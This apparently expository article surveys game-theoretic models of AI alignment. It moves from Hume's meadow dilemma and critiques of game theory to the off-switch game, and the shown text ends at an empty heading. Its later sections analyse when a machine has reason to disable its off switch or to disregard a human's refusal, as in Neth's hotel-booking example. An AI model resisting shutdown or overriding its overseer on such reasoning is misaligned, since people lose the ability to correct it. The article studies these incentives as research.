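# Game-theoretic models of superintelligence alignment: what they assume, what they leave out and where critics say they fail

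## How a game represents an alignment problem

Alignment is the task of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what the people it serves or affects want. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, add that the system should also follow social norms and ethical constraints. Much of the concern is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

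Some researchers study alignment with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its first general form in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates when the theory applies by comparing kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. The kicker need only consider the rock's mass, the slope and their own foot, but with a person they must also consider what that person expects and how they will respond. An AI system that fails in a fixed way is like the rock, and its makers need engineering more than game theory. A system is more like the person if it can foresee what its makers will do about a fault and choose its behaviour accordingly.

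Developers and states that each act sensibly in their own interest can together produce a result that none of them wants. For this reason, *Collective Action Problems*, from the textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, holds that making individual AI systems reliable is not enough to ensure safety.

In game theory, a game is a model that lists the players, the options open to each, what each knows, and the payoff each gets from every combination of choices. A player is anything whose choices an observer can describe as pursuing some outcomes over others, so a person, a bee, a firm or a country can be one. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. It covers everything the player cares about, which may include other people's welfare.

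### Two neighbours and a meadow

The philosopher David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century about two neighbours who could drain a meadow that they own in common. Call them Ada and Ben. Each can spend a day digging a ditch or stay at home, and each decides without knowing what the other has decided. Undrained, the meadow is worth 1 to each of them. Suppose that a ditch costs its digger 1 in labour and, because of the way the land slopes, mostly dries the other neighbour's half, which is worth 2 to that neighbour. If both dig, each ends with 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. Ada's payoff comes first in each cell:

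| | Ben digs | Ben stays home |
|---|---|---|
| Ada digs | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ada stays home | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben digs, Ada gets 2 by digging and 3 by staying home. If Ben stays home, she gets 0 by digging and 1 by staying home. Staying home is better for her in both columns, so it is her dominant strategy, meaning an option that is best for a player whatever the others do. Ben faces the same payoffs, so he stays home too, and they each get 1 instead of the 2 they would have got if both had dug.

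A more general method is to check in each cell whether either player would gain by changing only their own choice. Where both dig, Ada can move from 2 to 3 by staying home. Where only one digs, that player can move from 0 to 1 by staying home. Where both stay home, whoever switches to digging drops from 1 to 0. That last cell is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, and this one is worse for both neighbours than if both dug, as both can see.

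This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players who all follow their dominant strategies end up worse off than if they had all cooperated. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied puzzles with this structure at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and the name comes from a later story about two suspects and a prosecutor. Letting Ada and Ben talk, a common suggestion, doesn't solve the problem, because an unenforceable promise doesn't change the payoffs in the table. If Ada believes Ben's promise, she has even more reason to stay home and collect her 3.

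The dilemma does not require the neighbours to be unusually selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two saints, one of whom wants to feed the children of Calcutta and the other the children of Bogotá. An aid agency will give most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's city, and least if each names her own. The entry presents this as a prisoner's dilemma too, although neither saint wants anything for herself. The dilemma comes from how each player ranks the outcomes, so well-meaning players can face it when their goals differ.

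Now change one payoff. Suppose that two ditches meet in the middle and drain the meadow completely, so that joint digging is worth 4 to each neighbour instead of 2:

| | Ben digs | Ben stays home |
|---|---|---|
| Ada digs | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Ada stays home | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben digs, Ada now does better by digging (4 against 3). If he stays home, she still does better at home (1 against 0). Neither option is dominant any more, and the game has two equilibria, one where both dig and one where both stay home. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which cooperation is best for each player who expects the others to cooperate. Both sets of numbers come from Skyrms (2004), who argues in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* that the stag hunt deserves at least as much attention as the prisoner's dilemma.

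Whether Ada should dig now depends on how much she trusts Ben, and the payoffs in the table determine how much trust she needs. If she thinks that Ben will dig with probability *p*, digging brings her 4*p* on average and staying home brings 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so digging is better when *p* is above one half. If she could instead do outside work that pays 3 whatever Ben does, the threshold would rise to three quarters.

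Coordination is harder still with more neighbours. Hume thought that a thousand people could never agree to drain a meadow, but the plan can fail with far fewer. Suppose ten neighbours share the land, the work succeeds only if all ten dig, and Ada's payoffs are the same as in the second table. If she gives each of the other nine an independent 90% chance of turning up, the chance that all nine do is about 39%, so she should stay at home.

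### When one player moves first

So far, neither neighbour has seen the other's choice before deciding. Suppose instead that Ada decides on Monday, and Ben sees whether there is a ditch before deciding on Tuesday. We analyse games with ordered moves by backward induction, reasoning from the last move back to the first.

Under the original payoffs, Ben stays home whether or not he finds a ditch. If he finds one, he gets 3 for staying home and 2 for digging. If he finds none, he gets 1 for staying home and 0 for digging. Ada can work this out on Monday, so she expects 0 from digging and 1 from staying home, and she stays home too. Hume told nearly the same story about two farmers who could help each other at harvest. Each foresees that the other will not return the favour, and both lose their corn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* treats the story as an early case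 of this reasoning.

The same procedure gives a different result with the payoffs of the assurance game. If Ben finds a ditch, he compares 4 with 3 and digs. If he finds none, he stays home. Ada therefore compares 4 with 1 on Monday and digs. Letting Ben see her choice solves the assurance game but does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, so an adviser needs to find out which of the two games rivals are in before judging whether openness between them will help.

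### Prediction, testing and design

People build such models for different purposes, and a model can serve one of them well and another badly.

One purpose of a model is to predict what players will do. This is the most demanding purpose, because the payoffs have to match what real players want and the players have to reason roughly as the theory supposes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes whether it is rational to choose as the theory prescribes from whether people actually do. Many economists treat an equilibrium as a tool of analysis and do not expect to observe it directly. A researcher could watch Ada and Ben dig for a few seasons and adjust the payoffs. Nobody has a comparable record for a superintelligence, so a prediction about one rests on payoffs the modeller has assumed.

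A game can also serve the more modest purpose of testing whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that breaking a promise is foolish even when it brings an immediate gain, because nobody will cooperate with a promise-breaker afterwards. Skyrms turns this informal argument into what he calls an exact version. Players repeat the original prisoner's dilemma, with a 60% chance of another round after each one. One strategy, Trigger, cooperates until the other player defects and then never cooperates again. The other, Foole (Hobbes's name for the man who thinks cheating is wise), always defects. Two Triggers each earn 2 a round for an average of 2.5 rounds, or 5 in total. A Foole who meets a Trigger earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 4.5. Trigger therefore earns more than Foole against a Trigger, so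 Hobbes's conclusion follows in that case.

But the conclusion follows only under conditions that the prose version leaves out. Two Fooles earn 2.5 each, and a lone Trigger among Fooles earns 1.5, so a player who expects to meet Fooles should be one. Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, where a player does best to cooperate only if the other can be trusted to do the same. If the chance of another round falls below 50%, a player does better as a Foole even against a Trigger. At 40%, two Triggers earn about 3.3 each, while a Foole who meets a Trigger earns about 3.7. One can accept this analysis without believing that real people are Triggers or Fooles. Cai and colleagues are similarly careful about alignment. They try to say what game theory can guarantee under which assumptions, without claiming that it solves the problem.

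The third purpose is mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce the outcome the designer wants. Suppose the village council imposes a fine of 2 on anyone who stays home. With the fine subtracted from the payoffs in the original table, staying home brings Ada 1 if Ben digs and −1 if he doesn't. Digging still brings her 2 and 0, so it is now the dominant strategy.

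The wording of the rule matters as much as the size of the fine. If the council fines only a neighbour who stays home while the other digs, the payoff of 3 falls to 1 and the other payoffs don't change. The result is an assurance game, in which two neighbours who distrust each other can still both stay home without being fined. The council may also misjudge what its villagers want. If Ben has a bad back and a day's digging lowers his payoff by 3 instead of 1, he will pay the fine of 2 and stay home.

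### Six questions to ask of any model

Every result above depended on choices the modeller made before calculating anything. A critic who finds games too simple for social conflict can use the following questions to say which choice was wrong, and a defender can change that choice and check whether the result still holds. A result is robust if it holds under reasonable changes of this kind.

1. Who are the players? A table with two names on it may hide many more people. "Ben" could be a household that disagrees about ditches, and the model would then be treating it as a unitary player, a group with one set of aims and one decision. Even a single person can be hard to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a model by the philosopher Kavka in which a hungry shopper contains two players, one who cares about health and one who cares about taste. Each insists on its favourite snack,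 and the shopper goes without, although both would have settled for orange sherbet.

2. What can they do? Let either neighbour insist on renting the whole meadow to a tenant, which brings each of them 1.5 and ends the digging question. In the original game mutual idleness is then no longer an equilibrium, because anyone who expects the other to stay home prefers the rent. The dilemma depended on there being no such exit.

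3. What do they want? For a dominant strategy the order of the payoffs is enough. Ada's threshold of one half depended on their sizes too, and sizes are much harder to establish. A modeller who rescues cooperation by supposing that the players would feel guilty has written down a different game, and owes some evidence that the guilt is real.

4. What do they know? In the first table Ada needs to know only her own payoffs. In the assurance game with ordered moves she also needs to know Ben's. If she fears that he is the kind of neighbour who would rather leave her to dig alone, she should still dig on Monday as long as she puts the chance of that below three quarters.

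5. How well do they reason? Suppose that Ada and Ben know they will face the original dilemma exactly ten times. Backward induction begins with the tenth round, where there is no future cooperation left to protect, and works back to idleness in all ten. Yet a small doubt in Ada's mind about whether Ben reasons this way can make it sensible for her to cooperate in the early rounds.

6. Who sets the rules? The council that fined the idle neighbour appeared in neither table. It had no payoffs and faced no temptations, and it collected its fines without effort. Hobbes gave this job to a ruler with undivided power, whose own aims then matter a great deal. If Ben sits on the council, or can bribe it, the fine is one more move in the game and the table needs another player.

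## The objection that games are too simple for social conflict, and the replies

In *The Elephant in the Room* (2024), Rostcheck and Scheibling treat alignment as a social science problem and argue that game theory is unlikely to cope with the arrival of superintelligence. They think alignment researchers should learn from the many people who settle conflicts for a living without payoff tables. The paper opens with *When HARLIE Was One*, a 1972 novel by David Gerrold about an AI that becomes self-aware and comes into conflict with the society around it. A psychologist leads the novel's alignment team, but Rostcheck and Scheibling complain that real teams consist mostly of machine-learning experts.

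Rostcheck and Scheibling object, in a single sentence, that games rest on "inherently simplistic reductionist scenarios", while real conflicts happen in complicated social settings. Teachers, therapists and parole officers deal with such conflicts all the time, often with little information and little power. Rostcheck and Scheibling attribute their success to accumulated situational knowledge. An experienced parole officer recognises what kind of trouble a client is in, tries a technique that has worked before, and switches to another if it fails.

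Rostcheck and Scheibling give two reasons why this should work on a machine. First, language models learned from human culture, so they form associations from much the same material as people do. Second, even if an AI thought in a more alien way, so many people have been in conflict for so long that their stories probably already cover the important kinds of conflict.

A computing conference accepted this position paper for presentation in 2025, but the paper does not test its argument. No teacher or therapist tries to handle an AI system, and nobody compares the results with a game theorist's advice. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) called for people who could design rigorous experiments, and this argument needs such experiments. The argument is especially doubtful where it infers from a shared culture that human techniques will work on AI systems. Human culture contains blackmail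 and fraud as well as mediation, so a model trained on it could have learned to get round a therapist as easily as to respond to one.

The paper also counts too much as game theory. It lists five major topics under game-theoretic frameworks, but only race conditions are plainly a game, and the other four don't depend on game theory. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which concerns a single mind. Instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources, also concerns a single mind. Substrate independence, the idea that a mind could run on silicon as well as on neurons, belongs to the philosophy of mind. The Byzantine generals problem is a computer science problem about how the sound parts of a network can agree when other parts send false messages.

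### What "reductionist" covers

The word bundles together several complaints that need different answers.

One objection is that games have too few players. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, warn researchers against "reductionist traps", such as trying to align AI narrowly with one individual or with humanity as a whole. People disagree, so a system can suit one group and work against another.

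Game theory also assumes that players' aims are fixed. Edelman and Tan, in *Modeling Socially Embedded Agents & AI*, say that game theory, microeconomics and three neighbouring theories all start from an individual whose preferences do not change. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, argue that people and AI agents instead shape values through their dealings with each other. They imagine AI agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics company arranging aid after an earthquake. The agents all aim to deliver the aid, but they also pursue publicity, political advantage or profit, and they have to negotiate as they go.

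The rules are also fixed. Ada and Ben can only dig or stay home, and neither can add another option, but a parole officer who is making no progress can call the client's sister or ask for different conditions.

Finally, a payoff table leaves out context. Suppose two strangers each win a prize if they name the same number between 1 and 100. The table has a hundred equally good equilibria, but Thomas Schelling observed in the 1950s that people often both say 1. A shared sense of which number stands out helps them coordinate, and the table doesn't include it.

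Fixing one of these faults can make another worse. Kierans and colleagues respond to their own warning with a formal model that scores a population by how likely two randomly chosen members are to have incompatible goals, weighted by how much each cares. In one example, a customer, a shop and the shop's recommender system score 0.09 on groceries, where their goals mostly fit together, and 0.42 on household goods, where the system encourages impulse buying. The model can include thousands of people and AI systems at once, but it is no longer a game, because nobody in it makes a move or responds to anyone else. It also ignores differences in power and measures goals at only one moment, as Kierans and colleagues acknowledge, so it still treats the players' aims as fixed.

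### What a payoff leaves out

The political theorist S. M. Amadae makes a more basic complaint about what counts as valuable in game theory. The Center for Humane Technology's *The World That Game Theory Built*, which summarises a podcast interview with her, reports her view that the theory treats scarcity as the source of all value, so that one player's gain is another's loss. She argues that most of what people care about is friendship, love, family and other goods that do not run out when shared, and that payoffs never include these goods.

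Amadae's objection misdescribes the theory, because Ada and Ben both gain if both dig, and a payoff includes whatever a player cares about. Her objection is stronger if she means that modellers tend to include only what they can count.

Amadae's point about commitment, which she describes as keeping one's word regardless of strategic calculation, is harder to answer. Suppose that Ben has promised to dig, and a modeller takes 1.5 off his payoff for breaking the promise. If Ada digs, Ben now gets 2 for digging and 1.5 for staying home, so he keeps his word. But if someone adds 1 to his payoff for staying home, he gets 2.5 and breaks it. This isn't commitment in Amadae's sense, because Ben's choice still depends on the payoffs. The modeller could instead remove the option of breaking the promise, but then the model assumes the trust it was supposed to explain.

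Amadae's way out of the prisoner's dilemma is for players to ask themselves whether they would cooperate if the other player already had. Someone who answers yes has the preferences of an assurance game, and Amadae uses the word "assurance" herself. She disagrees with game theorists mostly about whether people can choose to become such players, since a standard model takes the payoffs as given.

She also worries that leaders who learn from the theory that ruthless competition is the only rational course may start to compete ruthlessly, and that AI systems built as strategic players would reinforce the habit. Her evidence is anecdotal (her students in Finland cooperate when she teaches them the dilemma). But a more detailed model would not solve this problem, because the harm would come from how people use the model.

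### Small models as tests of arguments

A defender can concede much of this objection and still find small games useful. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, describes the theory as an inquiry into the concepts people use when they reason about conflict, not an attempt to predict behaviour. On this view, models are still useful for checking arguments, as Skyrms used his to check Hobbes's.

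In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) use a game to test the claim that a system of well-aligned AI agents must itself be well aligned. Two agents each supply half of a service and choose the quality of their half, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse half, so humanity cares only about the lower quality. Each agent cares about that too, but also gets a bonus of 4 for supplying the lower quality, or 2 if the qualities are equal.

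If both agents choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. If one drops to 6, it gets 6 + 4 = 10 and the other gets 6. The other then does best by dropping to 5, which gives it 5 + 4 = 9. They keep undercutting each other until both supply 0, the only equilibrium. Humanity then gets the worst possible service, even though an agent's payoff never differs from humanity's by more than 4. This counterexample is enough to refute the claim that aligned parts always make an aligned whole.

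Whether the example should worry anyone in practice depends on how robust it is. If the bonus is only 1, an agent that drops from 7 to 6 lowers its payoff from 7.5 to 7, so both can stay at 7. The collapse requires a bonus worth more than two steps of quality, so a bonus of 1 is enough if the agents can adjust quality in steps of a tenth. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that with fine enough steps, the agents can be arbitrarily close to perfectly aligned and still end up at the lowest quality. A critic who wants to dismiss the result should therefore argue that real agents can't make small cuts in quality, or that someone would catch them.

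Other results are much more fragile. Rubinstein (2026), in *A ninny, an idiot and an economic theorist*, deliberately builds one from a Chekhov story about an employer who cheats his children's governess. The employer has 17 excuses, each for docking her pay by one ruble. He raises them one at a time, and she can accept each deduction or leave. Leaving costs her the equivalent of 8.5 rubles and him 100.

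Backward induction shows what each should do. With 8 or fewer excuses left, she will accept them all, because 8 rubles is less than 8.5. With 9 left, she would leave if he asked, because accepting the first would end up costing her 9. The employer foresees this and stops asking when 9 remain. So if he starts with 17 excuses, he can take 8 rubles and stop. If he starts with 18, accepting the first would again end up costing her 9, so she would leave. He therefore does better not to ask at all, and she loses nothing. In Rubinstein's version, the employer has 17 excuses, trusts the calculation and asks for the first ruble. The governess, who has already packed her suitcase, refuses and leaves.

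Rubinstein concludes that a model in economic theory is a story, which needs no predictive power and which readers should judge by whether it is interesting or meaningful. *Game Theory: A Severe Case of 'as if' Model Platonism*, a 2018 essay from the World Economics Association, calls this retreat defeatism and asks why anyone should spend time on models from which we learn nothing about the world. For alignment, the essay is too harsh on models used for criticism, since a counterexample can expose a bad argument even if it is unrealistic. The essay is right about models used for advice, because someone who tells a government how to treat a rival or an AI system needs a result that still holds when the number of excuses goes from 17 to 18.

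### Richer games and the folk theorem

The other obvious defence is to add what the simple model left out. In his 1991 paper, Rubinstein already partly agrees with the critics, since he thinks a good model has to include the relevant factors as the players themselves perceive them.

Game theory can represent much of what the critics find missing. Its models routinely include private information, as when Ada doesn't know which kind of neighbour Ben is. Cooperative game theory, a separate branch, studies coalitions, though it assumes that something enforces their agreements. Even the rules can change during play. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe games in which rivals take turns permanently giving up options, each checking that the other has done so before continuing, as two states might do with their warheads. But determining whether such a sequence can succeed is NP-hard in general, so no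 known method stays fast as the games get larger.

Norms fit in too. Suppose that Ada and Ben arrive with their carts at opposite ends of a narrow bridge:

| | Ben crosses | Ben waits |
|---|---|---|
| Ada crosses | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Ada waits | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |

Each driver wants to cross if the other waits, and to wait if the other crosses. If nothing distinguishes them, the only equilibrium in which both behave alike is for each to cross with probability two-thirds. They often collide, and each averages 1. If the village has a custom that the cart coming downhill goes first, the driver coming downhill expects the other to wait and gets 3 by crossing. The driver going uphill expects the other to cross, so waiting gets 1, while crossing would cause a collision and get 0. Neither gains by ignoring the custom, and if each comes downhill half the time, each averages 2.

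In a correlated equilibrium, an outside signal tells each player what to do, and no player gains by disobeying it alone. This is a decent model of a norm, and it answers part of the complaint that games leave out context. But more than one norm can fit the model. If two carts meet on a narrow hill road, letting the uphill cart go first works as well as letting the downhill cart go first. The model alone can't be used to determine which custom a village follows, so someone has to observe the village to find out.

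Players can also disagree about what game they are in. A hypergame, an idea that Bennett proposed in 1977, gives each player their own version of the game and, at the next level, their own picture of everyone else's version. Trencsenyi (2025), in *Hypergame Rationalisability*, applies it to the fall of France in 1940, using payoffs from an earlier study by Bennett and Dando. Germany's payoff comes first:

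| | France reinforces the Maginot Line | France reinforces the north | France counter-attacks in the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany attacks the Maginot Line | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Germany attacks in the north | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Germany attacks through the Ardennes | 3, 2 | 5, 0 | 2, 3 |

The French high command thought the Ardennes impassable for an army, so it considered only the first two rows and the first two columns of the table. In that smaller game the equilibrium is for both sides to go north, so it was sensible to send reinforcements there. If the Germans had expected France to consider all three of its options, their equilibrium choice would also have been north. Attacking through the Ardennes makes sense if they knew that the French were looking only north, because the attack then brings them 5 instead of 3. A single shared table cannot show this, because the German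 choice depended on what the French had left out of their own table.

With this much freedom, a modeller can explain almost anything. Trencsenyi's program starts from an outcome and searches for beliefs that would make it an equilibrium. When the outcome is mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and each player can be selfish, altruistic, hostile or cooperative, the program finds 16 hypergames that fit. In the French case, Trencsenyi fixed both sides' rankings of the outcomes beforehand, and only one set of German beliefs fit. A hypergame explains more if the modeller has evidence for the preferences and beliefs before looking at the outcome.

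Repeated games raise the same problem, and game theorists can state it exactly. In the original meadow, joint digging brings 2 each and joint idleness brings 1 each. If there is a 90% chance of another season after each one, Skyrms's Trigger players can keep up full cooperation. In a much less fair arrangement, Ada digs every season and Ben takes every third season off. Over a long run, Ada averages about 1.3 a season and Ben about 2.3. If either departs from the arrangement, both stay home for good.

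Ada is most tempted to stay home in the season before Ben's season off. Staying home would give her 3 that season and 1 in each later season, for an expected total of 12. She can expect about 13.4 if she sticks to the arrangement, so she digs. Ben has no reason to depart from it either, so the unfair arrangement is an equilibrium. Its mirror image, in which Ben does the extra work, is also an equilibrium, and so is the outcome in which both stay home for ever.

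The folk theorem, really a family of theorems, generalises this. Each player has a floor, the payoff that the others can hold them down to by acting together. If the game is likely enough to continue, any average payoffs that some pattern of play could produce, and that give every player more than their floor, are the payoffs of some equilibrium. In the meadow the floor is 1, because nobody can stop Ada from staying home, so any achievable payoffs above 1 can be sustained.

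The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but it doesn't predict what players will do. It also leaves open how robust the cooperation is. Conitzer and Oesterheld report a model by Moon and Conitzer in which news of a betrayal spreads through a network and others then punish the betrayer. As conditions gradually change in this model, cooperation drops abruptly from including everyone to including no one.

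Adding detail to a model can answer the objection that it is too simple, but each addition needs its own evidence. A critic who finds a two-player game unrealistic should be no more satisfied with a twelve-player game that uses invented numbers.

### AI systems as the players

Critics have long objected that game theory assumes players who calculate better than people do. This objection may be weaker when the players are machines. In *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) describe AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks, and call the synthetic version *machina economicus*. They suggest that economists' theories about designing rules may prove more relevant to such agents than they have been to people. Parkes told his engineering school, Harvard SEAS, that economics and AI already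 share a language of utility, probability and reasoning about others.

Parkes and Wellman claimed this only for AI that comes close enough to the ideal. They also wrote before the language models that Rostcheck and Scheibling have in mind, which learned from human writing. One recent result supports the economists. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, as the theory prescribes.

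Even perfect rationality would not make the textbook results apply to AI systems, which differ from textbook players in ways unrelated to how well they reason. Conitzer and Oesterheld show how much these differences can matter. Suppose that an AI system plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. In the usual analysis, the system should defect because defection is the dominant strategy. But the copy will almost certainly do the same thing, so the system could also reason that cooperating brings 3 and defecting brings 1. Philosophers have disagreed since at least 1969 about which reasoning is correct. Few people ever face such a choice, but software often runs in multiple copies.

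Programs may also be able to read each other's code before they play. One program that Conitzer and Oesterheld describe cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its choice. When it meets itself, each simulation starts another, until one of them hits the 1% chance and cooperates. All the simulations above then copy that choice, so both players cooperate. A player who switched to a program that always defects would average 1.03 instead of 3, getting 4 in 1% of cases and 1 in the rest.

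In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium for ordinary players, but mutual cooperation is also one when players can read each other's code. Anyone who relies on the rationality of AI systems has to rework the old results for such players. They also need to know the systems' goals, which rationality does not determine, and to decide whether a thousand copies of one system count as one player or a thousand.

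### Practitioners simplify too

Rostcheck and Scheibling contrast simple games with rich practical knowledge. But by their own account, practitioners succeed because they can "categorize the scenario", and culture stores conflicts as archetypes. Categorizing a case means ignoring most of its particulars. A parole officer who decides that a client is testing boundaries has a model of the client, with assumptions about what the client wants and how they will respond. A game theorist writes these assumptions down, so others can change them and see what happens, while the officer may find them hard to put into words.

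The two kinds of model still aren't equally good. The officer has handled many cases, seen how they turned out, and can drop a category that isn't working. A game theorist who writes down payoffs for a superintelligence has had no such feedback. A vague model corrected by twenty years of experience may well give better advice than an exact one with invented numbers.

That experience comes from conflicts between people, who have fairly similar abilities and live under institutions that restrain them, so it is unclear how far it extends to AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* points out that human societies soften conflicts through social norms, formal laws and institutions, and biological traits that favour cooperation, most of which have no counterpart among AI agents. Techniques that work where people can turn to a court may therefore work less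 well between AI agents.

Rostcheck and Scheibling would answer that culture has also used fiction to explore conflicts that have not happened yet. But a novelist who writes about a conflict with a machine chooses the machine's goals and intelligence, just as a modeller does, and need not check that the ending follows. Their other examples include teachers, who usually know more than their pupils, and parole officers, who can send a client back to prison. Yet Rostcheck and Scheibling expect that a superintelligence could evade any control people impose on it. People would then be in the pupil's position, while the professional experience the two cite was mostly gained in the teacher's.

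## One person and one machine: the off-switch game

An off switch gives a person control over a machine only if the machine leaves the switch alone. Even a machine with no survival instinct could have a reason to tamper with it, because most goals are harder to reach once someone has cut the power. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), Russell and three co-authors modelled this problem as a game to study when a machine would have a reason of its own to keep the switch working. Soares and others had earlier tried to adjust a machine's goals so that it would accept shutdown, but at best they got a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

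The game has two players, a person and a machine. The machine moves first and has three options. It can take an action without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off. The action is worth U to the person, and a machine that is off is worth 0 to her. The machine's payoff is the same as hers, so it tries to do what is good for her, but it does not know U.

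Researchers call this an assistance game, in which the machine tries to maximise a person's payoff but has to learn what that payoff is, partly from her actions. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites an argument by Shah and others that assistance games improve on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In an assistance game, one policy covers both learning and acting, so the machine may do better by asking before it acts.

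### Why a machine would wait

Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to it being worth −10. The person knows which it is and decides correctly.

| Machine's choice | Action worth +10 (probability 0.6) | Action worth −10 (probability 0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |

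Waiting is best because the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. It is worth 4 more than acting, because the machine avoids a 40% chance of losing 10, and 6 more than switching itself off, because the machine keeps a 60% chance of gaining 10.

The result does not depend on these numbers. A person who decides correctly always gets the larger of U and 0. The average of the larger can't be below the average of U or below 0, so

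E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over the machine's beliefs. The left side is what waiting brings and the right side is the better of the other two options. Waiting is strictly better whenever the machine gives some chance to the action being good and some chance to its being bad. Even a machine that is 99% sure of +10 gets 9.9 by waiting and 9.8 by acting.

The argument works only because the person's choice carries information about U. If lightning hit the switch half the time regardless of U, waiting would have an expected value of 1, halfway between the values of acting and being off, so the machine would do better to act.

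### When the person makes mistakes

If the person errs with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting brings 10 with probability 0.6 × (1 − *e*) and −10 with probability 0.4 × *e*. Its expected value is therefore 6 − 10*e*, and waiting is the better choice only if *e* is below 0.4.

The threshold of 0.4 is also how often the machine would be wrong if it acted on its own best guess. With equal stakes on both sides, the machine defers only to someone who errs less often than it does. If it is 90% sure of +10, the person has to be wrong less than 10% of the time. If it is certain of +10, acting brings 10 and waiting brings 10 × (1 − *e*), so waiting is worse unless the person never errs, in which case the two are equal.

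Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, they say, should not show the child a big red off switch. For adults they use a gentler model of error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

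Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′(U) measures how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows when the machine is unsure and the person's choices track U closely. The second is the machine's expected loss if she overruled it at random.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the person does best when the machine's uncertainty matches the evidence. If designers make the machine less sure than the evidence warrants, it has a stronger incentive to wait, but it asks for approval when it could have helped and chooses badly what to propose. This loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the machine can choose among. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes the need for a machine that is unsure enough to accept correction but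 sure enough to be useful.

### Neth's hotel

How reliable the person has to be in practice depends on how much the machine gains by asking. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an example adapted from Russell. Rob, a digital assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. In Russell's version, Rob thinks the booking is worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking now brings 10 on average, and asking first brings 18. Neth changes the range to −10 to 90, so booking now brings 40 and asking first brings only 40.5. Asking adds little because Rob is already 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel, and a bad booking would do her little harm.

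Neth then supposes that Alice's answer is misleading with probability *e*. She might be lying or deceiving herself, or Rob might mishear her. Asking then brings 40.5 − 41*e*, so Rob should book without asking once *e* exceeds about 1.2%. With Russell's original range, asking brings 18 − 26*e*, and Rob should ask as long as *e* is below about 31%. The error rate Rob can tolerate therefore depends heavily on his prior beliefs.

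Whether Rob should ask also depends on when Alice errs. Neth's figure assumes that she is as likely to give a misleading answer about a disastrous hotel as about a mediocre one. If she instead always answers correctly when more than 10 is at stake, and otherwise errs with probability *q*, asking brings 40.5 − *q*, which beats booking as long as *q* is below one half. A fifth of the possible values are such close calls, so almost 10% of Alice's answers could be wrong and Rob would still ask. The 1.2% figure is therefore sensitive to how errors are distributed, but Neth's general point still holds, since for any constant error rate above zero he can construct a case in which Rob is confident enough to stop asking. Lies and strategic answers also may not become rarer as the stakes rise.

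Neth's example shows that a machine can value Alice's opinion and still disregard her refusal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken deferring to learning, and a theorem proved by I. J. Good in 1967 shows that free information never makes a rational decision-maker foreseeably worse off. But a machine that defers gives up the option of hearing the answer and ignoring it. With an error rate of 2%, deferring brings slightly less than 40, while listening and then choosing freely brings exactly 40, because Rob makes the booking whatever Alice says.

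Good's theorem assumes a decision-maker who maximises average payoff and is certain to revise its probabilities by conditionalization, the standard rule. Neth doubts that real machines will meet either condition. Someone might deliberately build a cautious machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such a machine can prefer not to ask because the answer might mislead it. Exact conditionalization also takes too much computation in large problems, and a machine that knows it may update badly can have a reason to avoid information. One reply is that developers shouldn't build machines that follow other decision rules. Neth accepts that this is reasonable but objects that many people are themselves averse to risk and may want machines that share their caution.

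### A wrong starting belief

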